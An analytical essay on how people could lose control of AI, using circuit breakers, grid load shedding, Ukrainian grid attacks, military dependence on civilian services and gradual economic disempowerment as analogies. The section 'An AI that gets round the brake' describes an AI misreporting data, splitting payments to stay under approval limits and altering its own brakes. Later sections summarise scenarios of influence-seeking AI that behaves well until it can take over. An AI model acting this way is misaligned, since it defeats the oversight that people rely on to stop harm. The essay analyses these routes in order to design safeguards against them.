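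Like a person with a switch, a brake must detect the failure, decide and act within the intervention window.

An automatic brake avoids most of the delay of deciding what to do during a failure, because engineers made that decision when they set the limit. But they didn't know what the next failure would look like, so the limit may be too loose or apply to the wrong measurement.

AI could also shorten the window. In an opinion piece for POWER, a trade magazine, Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy warned that AI can find and exploit a software weakness within 15 minutes, while infrastructure companies take months to discover a cyberattack and recover from it. This overstates the gap, because it compares the time an attacker needs to get in with the time a defender needs to notice the attack and repair everything. Cutting off an attack can be much quicker than recovering from it. Simonovich also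 runs a business that sells industrial cybersecurity. Still, if the window is 15 minutes, operators would need to be able to apply a brake without holding a meeting first.

### A five-second pause

The best-documented success of an automatic brake came during the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices. Paul Scharre compared a flash war to this crash, which is evidence about AI only by analogy. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of the CFTC and SEC, the agencies that regulate American futures and share markets.

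At 2:32 pm, with investors already nervous about Greek debt, a fund manager's program began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The program was set to sell at 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. When other programs began to trade the contracts rapidly back and forth, volume rose, so the fund manager's program sold faster. The price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. By 2:45:28, orders to buy SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, had shrunk to a quarter of their morning level, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

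At that moment the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's Stop Logic paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. FIA, the futures industry's association, explains that the exchange designed Stop Logic to keep stop-loss orders from triggering one another. Drum (2010) quotes the regulators' finding that selling pressure eased during the pause and buyers showed more interest. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices stabilised and then began to rise.

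FOW reports that the fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, so the pause worked without anyone having to identify or stop the program that had started the trouble. It interrupted everyone else's reactions long enough for some buyers to come back. A single case can't rule out that prices would have recovered anyway, but slides from a joint meeting of the SEC and CFTC (2010) also date the start of the rebound to the pause. The market stayed fragile for a while because far fewer orders than usual were waiting to be filled.

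The pause covered only futures. In the share market, many buyers had withdrawn, and over the next few minutes some well-known companies' shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. Euromoney's *FX comment* describes the regulators' early hypothesis that an existing brake made this worse, because the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading when no other exchange did. Orders could go to the other exchanges, where there might be even fewer buyers.

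The SEC responded in June 2010 with a rule that required every exchange to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). From 2013, price bands replaced this rule. Exchanges now reject trades too far from a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the band is 5% either way during most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. The bands prevent trades at absurd prices, whereas the 2010 rule could act only after some had taken place.

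Circuit breakers can also backfire. On 24 August 2015 the bands caused nearly 1,300 pauses in American markets, which made it hard to value funds that held the paused shares. In January 2016 China introduced a breaker that closed its whole share market after a 7% fall. Investors rushed to sell before trading stopped, the market closed early on two of the breaker's first four days, and the authorities dropped it. The regulators' advisers thought the five-second pause had worked well in May 2010 but could be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. A pause helps most when prices have fallen for no good reason and traders need only a moment to see that.

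### A limit that nobody had connected

Knight Capital also had a limit, but it had no effect when the firm's software, which did not involve AI, malfunctioned on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, explains why.

The old function on Knight's eighth server split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It was supposed to stop once it had filled the original order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that triggered the stop and had not retested the function. Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion that it didn't own.

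These positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was only a number for staff to compare with their screens. Exceeding it didn't stop any orders. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic limit would have stopped the program almost at once. Even a $100 million limit would have stopped it within 41 seconds. With that limit, Knight would have lost about $7 million instead of $460 million, if losses had grown in proportion to the positions.

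Knight could also have detected the fault before the market opened. From 8:01 am, one of its systems sent staff 97 e-mails that named the old function, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After trading began at 9:30, senior staff saw the positions growing, but their monitoring screen didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. They also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect from the market. Knight knew how to build the automatic shutdown it needed, because another part of the firm had one for some strategies.

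The exchanges' circuit breakers were little help because they responded to price moves, while Knight's problem was the size of its positions. In 37 of the 154 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight was doing more than half the trading. But those moves could be spread over 45 minutes, and the breakers halted trading only if a price moved 10% within five minutes.

### An island short of power

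The time to intervene on a power grid can be too short for anyone to read an alarm. In a hypothetical example, relays separate a region from a failing European grid. Customers on the new island use 1,000 megawatts (MW), but its power stations produce only 700 MW.

The power stations' heavy spinning machines briefly cover the shortfall in power with energy stored in their rotation. This slows them down, and the grid's frequency, normally 50 hertz (Hz), or cycles a second, falls in step with their speed. Engineers describe the stored energy by an inertia constant, the number of seconds for which it could supply the machines' full rated output. Here the constant is 4 seconds and the rating is 1,000 megavolt-amperes, which for this purpose is the same as 1,000 MW.

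The shortfall is 0.3 of the rating, so the frequency first falls at

50 × 0.3 / (2 × 4) ≈ 1.9 Hz a second

The 2 appears because stored energy depends on the square of the speed, so a machine that slows by 1% gives up about 2% of its energy. If nothing responds, the frequency falls to 47.5 Hz in about 1.3 seconds. Below that, European power stations may disconnect to protect themselves, which would black out the island.

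Relays can prevent this by load shedding, automatically cutting off some customers so that the rest keep their power. Suppose they act at 49 Hz, where European grids usually begin shedding load, and take a fifth of a second to disconnect 300 MW of demand.

| Seconds after separation | Frequency | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 Hz | The island is 300 MW short |
| 0.53 | 49 Hz | Relays detect the fall |
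| 0.73 | 48.6 Hz | Relays cut off 300 MW of demand, and the fall stops |
| 1.33 | 47.5 Hz | Without load shedding, power stations would start to disconnect |

A smaller shortfall would give people hardly any more time to react. If the island were only 50 MW short, the frequency would still fall to 47.5 Hz in eight seconds. With half the inertia, the 300 MW shortfall would bring it that low in two-thirds of a second. Inertia is falling on many grids because wind farms, solar panels and batteries connect through electronics and usually add little inertia. But a large battery can start to supply power within a fraction of a second, so an island with one might not need to cut anyone off.

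Load shedding solves only a shortage of power, so it did not prevent the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, where the problem was high voltage. Islanding can stop a cascade from spreading into an island, but if every island uses the same faulty AI scheduler, they may all fail separately.

### Closing breakers by hand in Ukraine

Manual fallback is much slower than a relay, but it can work when the automation itself is the problem. On 23 December 2015 hackers attacked three Ukrainian power companies within half an hour and cut off about 225,000 customers. The hackers were people rather than AI agents, so the case is again an analogy. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) describes how they did it. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, produced it with E-ISAC, the American power industry's centre for sharing threat information.

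The hackers had been inside the companies' networks for more than six months. They locked dispatchers out of their own workstations and used the companies' control software to open circuit breakers at 27 or more substations. They wiped computers and, at one company, flooded the call centre with thousands of calls. They also overwrote the software in devices that carried commands to the substations, so the dispatchers couldn't have closed the breakers remotely even if they had regained control of their workstations.

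Staff drove to the substations, switched the equipment to manual and closed the breakers by hand. According to SANS, all customers had power again within three to six hours. SANS praised the crews but warned that more automated companies might be unable to restore large parts of their grids manually. Restoring control took longer than restoring power, and two months later the three companies were still operating under restrictions.

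The attack affected only a small part of Ukraine's grid, and restoring power by hand gets much harder as the number of sites grows. Suppose a company has 15 crews, and each needs an hour and a half to reach a substation and restore it. They could restore 30 substations in three hours, but 600 would take two and a half days. By then the batteries in most phone masts would be flat, so the crews would have trouble getting instructions.

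### Whether people will still know how

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people with the rare, difficult cases while taking away the everyday practice that would prepare them. Air France Flight 447 is an example. In 2009, ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot, which was not AI, switched off. The pilots stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died less than five minutes later. French investigators found that the crew had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude.

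If a company automates a job completely, within a generation it may have no former workers left who could return to do it manually. The BBC reported that when ransomware hit the aluminium maker Norsk Hydro in 2019, some production lines switched to manual operation and long-retired workers came back to help. The fallback worked partly because those workers were still alive and willing to come.

Some recent evidence suggests that AI itself can weaken skills. Doctors use colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some dates but not others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three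 months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

The 19 doctors had almost 28 years' experience on average, so they are unlikely to have forgotten within three months how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI become less attentive without it. If so, the problem starts much sooner than the gradual loss of knowledge that Bainbridge worried about, though it may be easier to reverse.

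But AI may not have caused all, or even most, of the fall. The study compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors to use AI, and the patients differed somewhat. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take many more patients from their waiting lists. The two centres that had found the most adenomas before AI also had the largest falls, and unusually high rates tend to drop back towards the average anyway. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before.

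Even with AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI. They may have become so inattentive that AI couldn't make up for it, or something else may have changed, such as the kind of patient. The difference is small enough that it could also be chance.

Other studies have not found the same decline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial from 2025, describes a study by Okumura and colleagues of more than 4,700 examinations at one centre over three years. Doctors' performance without AI did not decline, and those who were already good at finding adenomas improved. Some of the researchers had helped to develop the AI system, which gave them an interest in this result. A separate trial found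 neither a gain nor a loss of skill, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*.

So the medical evidence for deskilling is weak. It is also a poor guide to power grids, because the Polish doctors still examined patients without AI on many days, while a dispatcher whose AI runs every day gets no such practice. Power companies could copy the doctors by running part of the grid by hand a few days each month, but they would lose some of the efficiency they bought the AI for.

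### An AI that gets round the brake

No AI system hid what it was doing or interfered with the brake in any of these cases. An AI might feed people false data, do damage while staying below the limits that trigger the brake, or control the brake itself.

Brakes that take their own measurements are the least vulnerable to false data. A frequency relay measures the electricity in the wires beside it, and an exchange records every trade, so an AI can't defeat either by misreporting its own position. Manual operation is more vulnerable, because people switch to it only when they think something is wrong. If an AI system reports that a reservoir it manages is 60% full when it is 95% full, the staff will leave the gates shut, even if they know how to open them by hand. A separate gauge that the AI can't alter would prevent this, as long as somebody checks it.

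An AI that stays below the limits is harder to stop. A rule that halts trading after a 10% fall in five minutes wouldn't stop a share from falling 1% every five minutes and losing almost 10% in 50 minutes. An agent that needs approval for payments above $10,000 could spend $9.9 million in a thousand payments of $9,900, unless its total spending was also limited. It might do this without scheming, if its training rewarded it for finishing tasks without interruption and it learned that smaller payments go through.

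Islanding and load shedding are little use against slow damage. A scheduler can drain a region's batteries all afternoon while the frequency stays at 50 Hz. But slow damage leaves more time to respond, so even a daily check by a person might catch it in time.

A brake is least useful when the AI can change the brake's settings. The hackers in Ukraine could open breakers because the dispatchers' workstations had permission to, and an AI system with the same permissions could do the same. Engineers increasingly adjust grid relays over a network, which saves thousands of trips to substations but also lets software reach the relays. Dubber and Lazar want infrastructure to keep analogue backups, which no program can rewrite. For an office agent, a cheaper safeguard is to keep its spending limit in a separate system that the agent has no permission to change.

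The reply to the civilian account is therefore convincing for fast failures that affect something a machine can measure independently, such as a price or a frequency. It is much less convincing for an agent whose individual actions all look normal, and it fails if companies give AI control of the brakes.

### Damage that nobody can undo

A late brake may still be good enough if people can reverse the harm. After the Flash Crash, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at extreme prices. In Knight's case, they cancelled trades in only six stocks, and the firm needed $400 million from investors to survive. But much of the money Knight lost went to other traders, so the economy as a whole lost far less than Knight did.

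Crews can close a breaker by hand in minutes, but they have to replace equipment that has been destroyed. In 2007 engineers at Idaho National Laboratory showed that software commands alone could wreck a 27-ton diesel generator, by repeatedly disconnecting it and reconnecting it out of step with the grid until it shook itself apart. Large transformers are even harder to replace, because manufacturers build them to order and a new one can take two years or more to arrive.

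Restoring power manually can even damage equipment. In December 2016 hackers cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour and tried but failed to disable protective relays. The security company Dragos later argued that the hackers had expected Ukrainian crews to restore power by hand, as they had the year before. Without working relays, reconnecting the lines might have destroyed equipment.

Restoring service does not undo irreversible harm, so intervention can prevent that harm only if it comes before the damage occurs. If a patient's ventilator has a 30-minute battery, a crew that restores power in three hours is too late. The crew would also be too late to save a transformer that overheats in ten minutes, which is why relays normally disconnect equipment before it fails, even if customers lose power. An AI system with permission to override those relays to maintain service could do more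 lasting harm than one that caused a blackout.

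## How armed forces depend on civilian power, cloud and logistics

Armed forces buy most of their electricity, and much of their computing and transport, from companies that also serve civilians. A failure in civilian infrastructure can therefore disrupt a military operation, and an attack on a military supplier can disrupt civilian life. This means the civilian and military routes to losing control of AI may partly overlap. For example, people could lose control of a military AI system because a civilian service it relies on failed.

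This could happen in three ways. An army could lose support, such as power, fuel or data. People could lose the ability to supervise autonomous systems that keep running after the link to them fails. Or officials could misread an accidental outage as an attack. Nobody has shown that AI caused any of the failures described here, so they are evidence about AI only by analogy.

### What the US military buys from civilian companies

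The best official count of critical sites is an old one, GAO's *Defense Critical Infrastructure* (2009), which surveyed the 34 sites and other assets that the Pentagon considered most important to its missions. All 34, some of them abroad, needed electricity continuously, and 31 got it mainly from commercial grids. At least 24 had lost power in the previous three years, for up to seven days, and the outages disrupted the missions of three. Only seven had coordinated with their local electricity company.

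The dependence has hardly changed since then. GAO cited an estimate that 99% of the electricity used on American bases came from outside them. In 2026 an assistant secretary of defense, Dale Marks, put the share for the whole department at 98%, according to the Center for Climate & Security (2026). These percentages don't show how many missions would stop in a blackout, because many sites have backup power.

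The Pentagon also rents computing. In December 2022 it awarded cloud contracts to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, worth up to $9 billion in total and running until 2028. The companies keep classified work in separate data centres, so a fault in their commercial service wouldn't necessarily reach it, though it could if both ran the same defective software.

The Senate Armed Services Committee reported in 2014 that commercial airlines provided more than 90% of the US military's capacity to move passengers and over a third of its capacity to move bulk cargo. The committee also found that hackers linked to China had broken into transport contractors' systems at least 20 times in about a year, and that the military's transport command knew of only two of these break-ins.

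American forces rely on commercial railways and public roads to reach their ports (Defense Science Board, *Department of Defense Dependencies on Critical Infrastructure*, 2024). The board, a panel of outside advisers, adds that the military's suppliers have outsourced much of their own work, which makes the dependence hard to trace. It warns that attacks on infrastructure at home might keep American forces from reaching a war.

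This dependence limits what the chain of command can achieve, because an admiral can't order a power company to reconnect a naval base first. *The Hidden Security Challenge* (Santos, 2026) drew on 26 interviews and found that nobody has clear authority to make sure bases get the power they need. State officials tend to treat a base like any other large customer. The Defense Science Board found that the Pentagon hadn't told the electricity industry what to restore first after a long outage.

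### When support stops

When a civilian supplier fails, a base normally switches to its own backup. The mission stops if the backup doesn't start or runs out before the outage ends. During Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, power cuts affected more than a dozen American military installations, according to Converge Strategies (2024). Soldiers' families, defence companies and the local water and gas utilities lost power too, so a base with working generators could still be short of staff and water.

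Ukraine's forces use thousands of terminals for Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, to communicate and to fly some of their drones. On 24 July 2025 Starlink failed around the world. A SpaceX vice president blamed internal software in the core network (Protz, 2025, *Starlink back online overnight*).

Ukrainian units were without Starlink for about two and a half hours. *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications* (Hunder, 2025) reported that crews carried out combat missions without a video feed and used attack drones for reconnaissance. A drone commander said his unit had postponed several missions, according to Polskie Radio. The outage made the army less able to fight, but there were no reports of drones that nobody could stop.

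Losing civilian support such as power or cloud services usually makes a loss of control over AI less likely, because AI needs power and data as much as people do. The danger is a failure that disables the people in charge but not the AI. For example, a blackout could cut off a headquarters' screens and phones while an air defence battery with its own generator keeps choosing targets. Officers who are short of information might also let an AI system make decisions they would normally make themselves, and leave those permissions in place after the power returns. Neither happened in Texas or Ukraine, where the failures led to delay and improvisation.

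### When the link fails but the machine keeps going

When people lose contact with an autonomous system that still has power, they can no longer supervise it. The system carries on with its last instructions. If it makes a mistake or the situation changes, nobody can correct it until the link returns.

In August 2025, another global Starlink outage interrupted a US Navy test off California and left two dozen uncrewed boats drifting for almost an hour, according to Jeans (2026), in *Exclusive-Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX*. The boats stopped working rather than continuing on their own, so the outage only delayed the test. That April, the Navy had found that Starlink struggled to maintain a solid connection when operators controlled many boats and flying drones at once. The link may therefore become less reliable as a fleet grows.

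When a drone loses its link in peacetime, the safest response is to stop, but in a war this would let an enemy halt a whole fleet by jamming its signals. Armed forces therefore have a good reason to build drones that keep working alone. Under the US directive on autonomous weapons, a drone meant to attack only targets that a person has selected must not start choosing its own when communications fail. This rule doesn't cover weapons designed to choose targets by themselves.

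The harm from an outage depends heavily on what armed machines are allowed to do alone. Suppose each of 24 armed boats inspects ten vessels an hour and wrongly classifies 1% of them as hostile. During a two-and-a-half-hour outage, the boats inspect 600 vessels and get about six wrong. Those mistakes do little harm if the boats must hold fire without a link, but if they may attack, they could fire on six innocent ships before anyone can intervene.

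The timing of outages matters as well as their length. Suppose people fail to stop 1% of a fleet's dangerous errors while the link works, and 50% while it is down. If the link is down 1% of the time and errors are spread evenly over time, people will fail to stop about 1.5% of them. But an enemy will jam the link during battles, when the fleet makes most of its decisions. If 10% of the errors happen during that 1% of the time, people will fail to stop about 6%.

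Losing control this way would require a system that is allowed to continue a dangerous action and has no second link or time limit to stop it. The Army's planned self-copying cyber agents fit this description better than physical drones, which run out of fuel.

A link can also fail because its owner cuts it. Jeans cites an earlier Reuters report that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, unexpectedly switched off Starlink for Ukrainian troops as they tried to retake territory. Cutting a link would stop a drone that waits for instructions, but a more autonomous one would keep operating without supervision.

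Bryan Clark, a specialist in autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, told Reuters that Starlink's low price and wide availability were worth the risk of outages. He may well be right for boats that stop when they lose contact, but the argument is weaker if they keep firing.

### From a Ukrainian army network to German wind turbines

The failure can also spread from a military target to civilians. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, hackers attacked a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. Ukraine's armed forces were among the network's customers. The hackers got into the part of the network that manages customers' modems and sent commands that overwrote the modems' memory. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia.

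The commands disabled tens of thousands of modems across Europe, many of them far from the war. The German manufacturer Enercon lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines, which could together generate 11,000 megawatts. Viasat sent nearly 30,000 replacement modems, and reconnecting most of the turbines took weeks.

The turbines kept generating power because each had a controller that could run it without the satellite link. People had lost much of their supervision of a large group of civilian machines, but the machines kept doing something safe and fairly simple. The loss would have mattered more if the grid had urgently needed the turbines to change their output, or if they had depended on a central AI system for instructions.

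Ukraine's army was probably the main target, so the loss of contact with Enercon's turbines shows how an attack with a military aim can cause a failure that looks purely civilian. A count of incidents by sector would list this failure under energy and omit its cause.

### When an accident looks like an attack

On 24 November 1961 a telephone switch in Colorado broke, and the US Air Force's bomber command lost contact with the headquarters for air defence and with the radars that watched for Soviet missiles. All the lines ran through that switch, but they were supposed to be independent, so an attack seemed more likely than several failures at once. Bomber crews prepared to take off. A B-52 flying near the radar base at Thule, in Greenland, then reported that the base was intact.

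People can mistake a civilian failure for an attack when the failure cuts off the information that would explain it and officials have to guess. If they prepare to strike back, the other side may see the preparations and respond. In 1961 the crews needed time to get ready, and somebody could check on Thule from the air.

In November 2026, conditions in Washington made a similar mistake more likely. The United States was in conflict with Iran, and outages at Microsoft, the FAA and JPMorgan had already made people suspicious. On 17 November the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, lost NSANet, the internal network its staff use to share classified information. IBTimes UK's *From FAA Flight Halts to NSA Net* (2026) reported that the president was in Asia, on his way to meet the leaders of China and Russia.

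The NSA told most staff at its headquarters to stay away. Freedom Bunker's *Something Is Very Wrong At The NSA* (2026), which draws on NBC and Fox News, says the outage also hit a site in Georgia that handles intelligence on the Middle East. The network was still at least partly down on the 19th. By the 20th it seemed to be working again, according to DiMolfetta's *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (2026).

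Some of the speculation that week came from the government. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that someone he knew in the technology industry thought "SI", or superintelligence, could have caused the outages. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reported that he also said he was 98% certain they weren't cyberattacks. The idea of an AI attack was less outlandish than it would have been a year earlier. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months.

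In Congress, Dan Goldman pressed the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, on whether so many failures could be a coincidence. Clayton replied there was no sign they were related. Chris Krebs, a former head of the government's cybersecurity agency, said AI-based attacks did happen but this wasn't one, according to Information Age's *NSA outage raises questions over global IT failures*.

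Clayton had explained the outage on the day it became public, saying that it was not an attack by another country and that many organisations were having trouble as they patched old systems (Tucker and Toropin, 2026, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*). The NSA could explain its outage quickly because its own staff had just installed the patch. When an outage has no such obvious trigger, its cause can stay unclear for much longer. In October 2026 the Pentagon was still treating freezer failures that had spoiled food at American bases in August as a suspected cyberattack, according to a summary on RealClearDefense.

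AI played an indirect part in the NSA outage. The patch was for serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The Indian Express' *US security communications network goes down, 'code orange' issued* reported that AI tools had helped researchers exploit the flaws, which led agencies and companies to install patches. AI may therefore cause more outages by finding software flaws faster than people can safely fix them.

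Nobody is known to have prepared a military response to the NSA outage. People had days to discuss it, and it didn't hide missiles or troops from view. To be more dangerous, an outage would have to affect a warning system during a crisis and leave only minutes to respond. A war started by mistake would be a loss of control of AI if automated forces, rather than leaders, misread the outage, for example because their rules treated a lost signal as jamming, and if people couldn't stop the fighting that followed.

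### How long backup power lasts

Military bases have generators for blackouts, and GAO found that the Pentagon relied mainly on diesel generators with enough fuel for a short time. Yousef's *Integrating Backup Generators as a Virtual Power Plant* says these generators work well in short disruptions, but most bases run each one separately, so a spare generator at one building may not be able to power the next. Santos found that staff did not often check backup systems and that many missions had no working backup.

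Even a well-kept generator is less dependable in a long blackout. Suppose one breaks down on average once in 1,500 hours of running. The chance that it lasts for *t* hours is then

e^(−t/1,500)

A single generator has a 99% chance of running through a 12-hour blackout but only an 80% chance of lasting two weeks. With two such generators, each able to carry the whole load, the chance that at least one lasts two weeks rises to 96%, provided they fail independently. If both burn contaminated fuel from the same tank, the second hardly improves the odds.

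Some bases are building microgrids, small grids that can disconnect from the public grid and share power between buildings. The Department of Defense's *Energy Resilience and Conservation Investment Program* describes one at Anniston Army Depot in Alabama that should supply critical equipment for at least 14 days. Microgrid Knowledge reports a similar plan for Fort Buchanan in Puerto Rico, with solar panels, wind turbines, a battery and four diesel generators.

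Two weeks of backup power would have been far more than enough for the North American blackout of 2003 or the Spanish and Portuguese blackout of 2025, but not enough for the months that parts of Puerto Rico went without power after Hurricane Maria. Fuel deliveries can keep a microgrid running for longer, but the drivers need open roads and working pumps.

Santos explains that American law requires every base to have power for its critical missions 99.9% of the time by the end of 2030. That target allows almost nine hours without power every year, or a single two-week blackout every 39 years, which could be much worse if it came during a war.

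Backup power can make a loss of supervision worse, because it keeps an autonomous system running without restoring the communications link to its supervisors. This could happen if a base's generators kept working while the phone network around it was dead. The communications used for supervision need to keep working for at least as long as the system does.

### Separate networks with shared software

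A separate network protects against some of these failures. NSANet has no connection to the internet, so a fault at Microsoft or an attack on a public website would have had great difficulty reaching it. But its staff still had to patch a programming language that civilian websites also use, and some systems didn't restart.

Having several networks helped more. The NSA kept collecting foreign intelligence, and officials said other secure networks could still carry urgent messages to the president. Attack of the Fanboy's *NSA internal network used to share classified information faces an outage* reports a former senior official's view that NSANet is a network of networks and unlikely to fail completely. He expected some effect on analysis and reporting, but thought staff would find a way to do the most urgent work.

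Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, also called for more varied communications after the July outage. Euromaidan Press' *Frontline without internet* reported that Starlink had a second major outage within two months. Oleksandr Dmitriev, whose company collects video from thousands of Ukrainian drone crews, wanted local systems that don't need the internet. A local radio link has a shorter range, and an enemy can jam it, but a software fault at SpaceX wouldn't disable it. A drone that could use either link would lose supervision only if both failed at once. An accident is unlikely to cause that, but a determined enemy might.

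## Slow loss of control through economic dependence on AI

People could also lose control of AI slowly, without an outage, an attack or a malfunction. In this civilian scenario, companies and governments hand over work to AI systems that do it well, until people have little say in what the economy produces or what the state does. Circuit breakers can't help, because there is no price crash or drop in grid frequency to trigger them. The people who could switch the systems off have little reason to, since each system is useful.

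Kulveit and colleagues give this argument in most detail and call the process gradual disempowerment.

### Why institutions have needed people

The argument starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Voters, strikers and customers steer institutions on purpose, but people also have influence because institutions can't function without them. Companies pay wages because they need workers, and they make what workers want because workers spend those wages. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%.

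States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools even if its leaders care little about children. Cultures need people to pass them on, so an ideology that ruins its believers has tended to die out with them. This dependence has protected people only weakly, since many harmful ideologies have lasted for generations.

AI could remove the economy's need for human workers. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to jobs the machines couldn't do. If AI could do nearly all mental work more cheaply than people, workers would have far fewer jobs to move to. Much of the argument depends on AI reaching that point, and on robots eventually doing most physical work too.

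Competition can lead to a loss of control even if nobody wants it, because it rewards whoever hands the most over to AI. A company that waits for a manager to approve each decision loses business to one that lets AI decide at once. The law adds to the pressure, because an employer owes a human worker a minimum wage and safe conditions but owes an AI system nothing. Students may also avoid training for jobs they expect AI to take, which leaves employers with fewer people to hire and more reason to automate. Governments face similar pressure from rival states.

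People could try to use their influence in one area to resist in another, for example by voting for laws that protect jobs. But companies that profit from automation can spend some of that money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. Kulveit and colleagues add that even successful resistance may only move the problem from the economy to the state.

### A state that no longer lives on wages

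Suppose AI doubles a country's income but halves its wages. The government taxes wages and profits at 30% and uses the extra revenue to support people who have lost work. The figures are invented and in billions of dollars.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 600 | 300 |
| Profits | 400 | 1,700 |
| Tax from wages | 180 | 90 |
| Tax from profits | 120 | 510 |
| Share of tax that comes from wages | 60% | 15% |
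| Benefits paid to households | 0 | 300 |
| Workers' household income after tax, with benefits | 420 | 510 |

This looks like a success. Households have about a fifth more money than before, and after paying the benefits the government still has $300 billion for everything else.

But citizens now depend on the government for money more than it depends on them. Before, a general strike would have cut off 60% of tax revenue directly and most of the rest soon afterwards, because companies couldn't make profits without workers. Now it would cut off 15%. Households get almost 60% of their income from the government, which could punish a troublesome region by delaying its payments. The finance ministry also gains more from cheap electricity for data centres than from better schools. If a large AI company threatens to leave unless the government drops a safety rule, ministers have to consider that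 the company's taxes help pay for households' benefits.

Kulveit and colleagues compare such a country to a rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue rather than taxes on its citizens. Rulers of these states can often buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and they have less need to listen to everyone else. But researchers disagree about whether oil harms democracy. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that countries generally didn't become less democratic over the long run as they came to rely on oil. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and still is, but it also still needs its workers, so its example doesn't show what would happen in a state that needed hardly any.

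### Whether the AI has to be misaligned

In this example, every AI system can do exactly what its owner wants. Solving misalignment would therefore not prevent gradual disempowerment and might speed it up, because companies hand over more work to AI they can trust. Other accounts of slow failure depend more on AI having the wrong goals.

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a two-part scenario. In the first part, AI becomes very good at achieving whatever people can measure. A police force might ask it to reduce reported crime and end up with fewer reports instead of fewer crimes. As this happens in companies, schools and ministries, the figures improve while people lose the ability to get what they wanted. This requires only mild misalignment, since the systems pursue a poor target without plotting against anyone.

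In the second part, training accidentally produces systems that seek influence, because behaving well is a good way to gain it. They cooperate for as long as doing so helps them gain influence. Then a war or a cyberattack causes many automated systems to fail together, people can't recover, and the influence-seeking systems no longer have a reason to behave. This scenario requires serious misalignment, and the loss of control is only partly slow because it ends in a sudden common-cause failure.

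Readers of the post raised two good objections. The systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose from a collapse, so they might help prevent it. And people with fairly well-behaved AI could use it to build better-behaved AI before they lost control. Christiano replied that he thought people would probably solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) imagined a "production web" of automated companies that come to serve one another. It begins with software that advises managers and soon replaces them. Companies that keep human managers can't match their competitors' prices, and most of them close. The automated companies prefer to trade with each other because people negotiate too slowly. Eventually, companies in materials, construction, power, freight and manufacturing can supply everything the others need, without human workers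 or customers.

The companies' software has learned its goals by imitating business leaders, so it pursues a mixture of profit, size, market share and status. At first the companies sell people cheap and useful products. Later they use up farmland and drinking water, but by then people rely on them for basic needs and can't agree on when or how to stop them. Even a successful shutdown would lead to decades of hardship.

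This scenario requires the companies' collective goals to be misaligned, but no single program has to disobey its owner. The closed loop is the hardest step to believe, because it requires robots that can build and repair almost anything. Courts, tax offices and landowners would also have to allow it.

Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that, even without misaligned AI, many smaller harms could gradually weaken society until a shock that it would once have survived destroys it. In her scenario for 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have ruined public debate, and governments use AI to watch their citizens. Hackers then use AI to black out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out and regional conflicts grow into larger wars, because countries no longer trust each other enough to respond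 together.

Many of these harms come from people who misuse AI. The decline is slow but ends suddenly, as in the second part of Christiano's story, so the brakes and backups that contain ordinary failures would still be useful.

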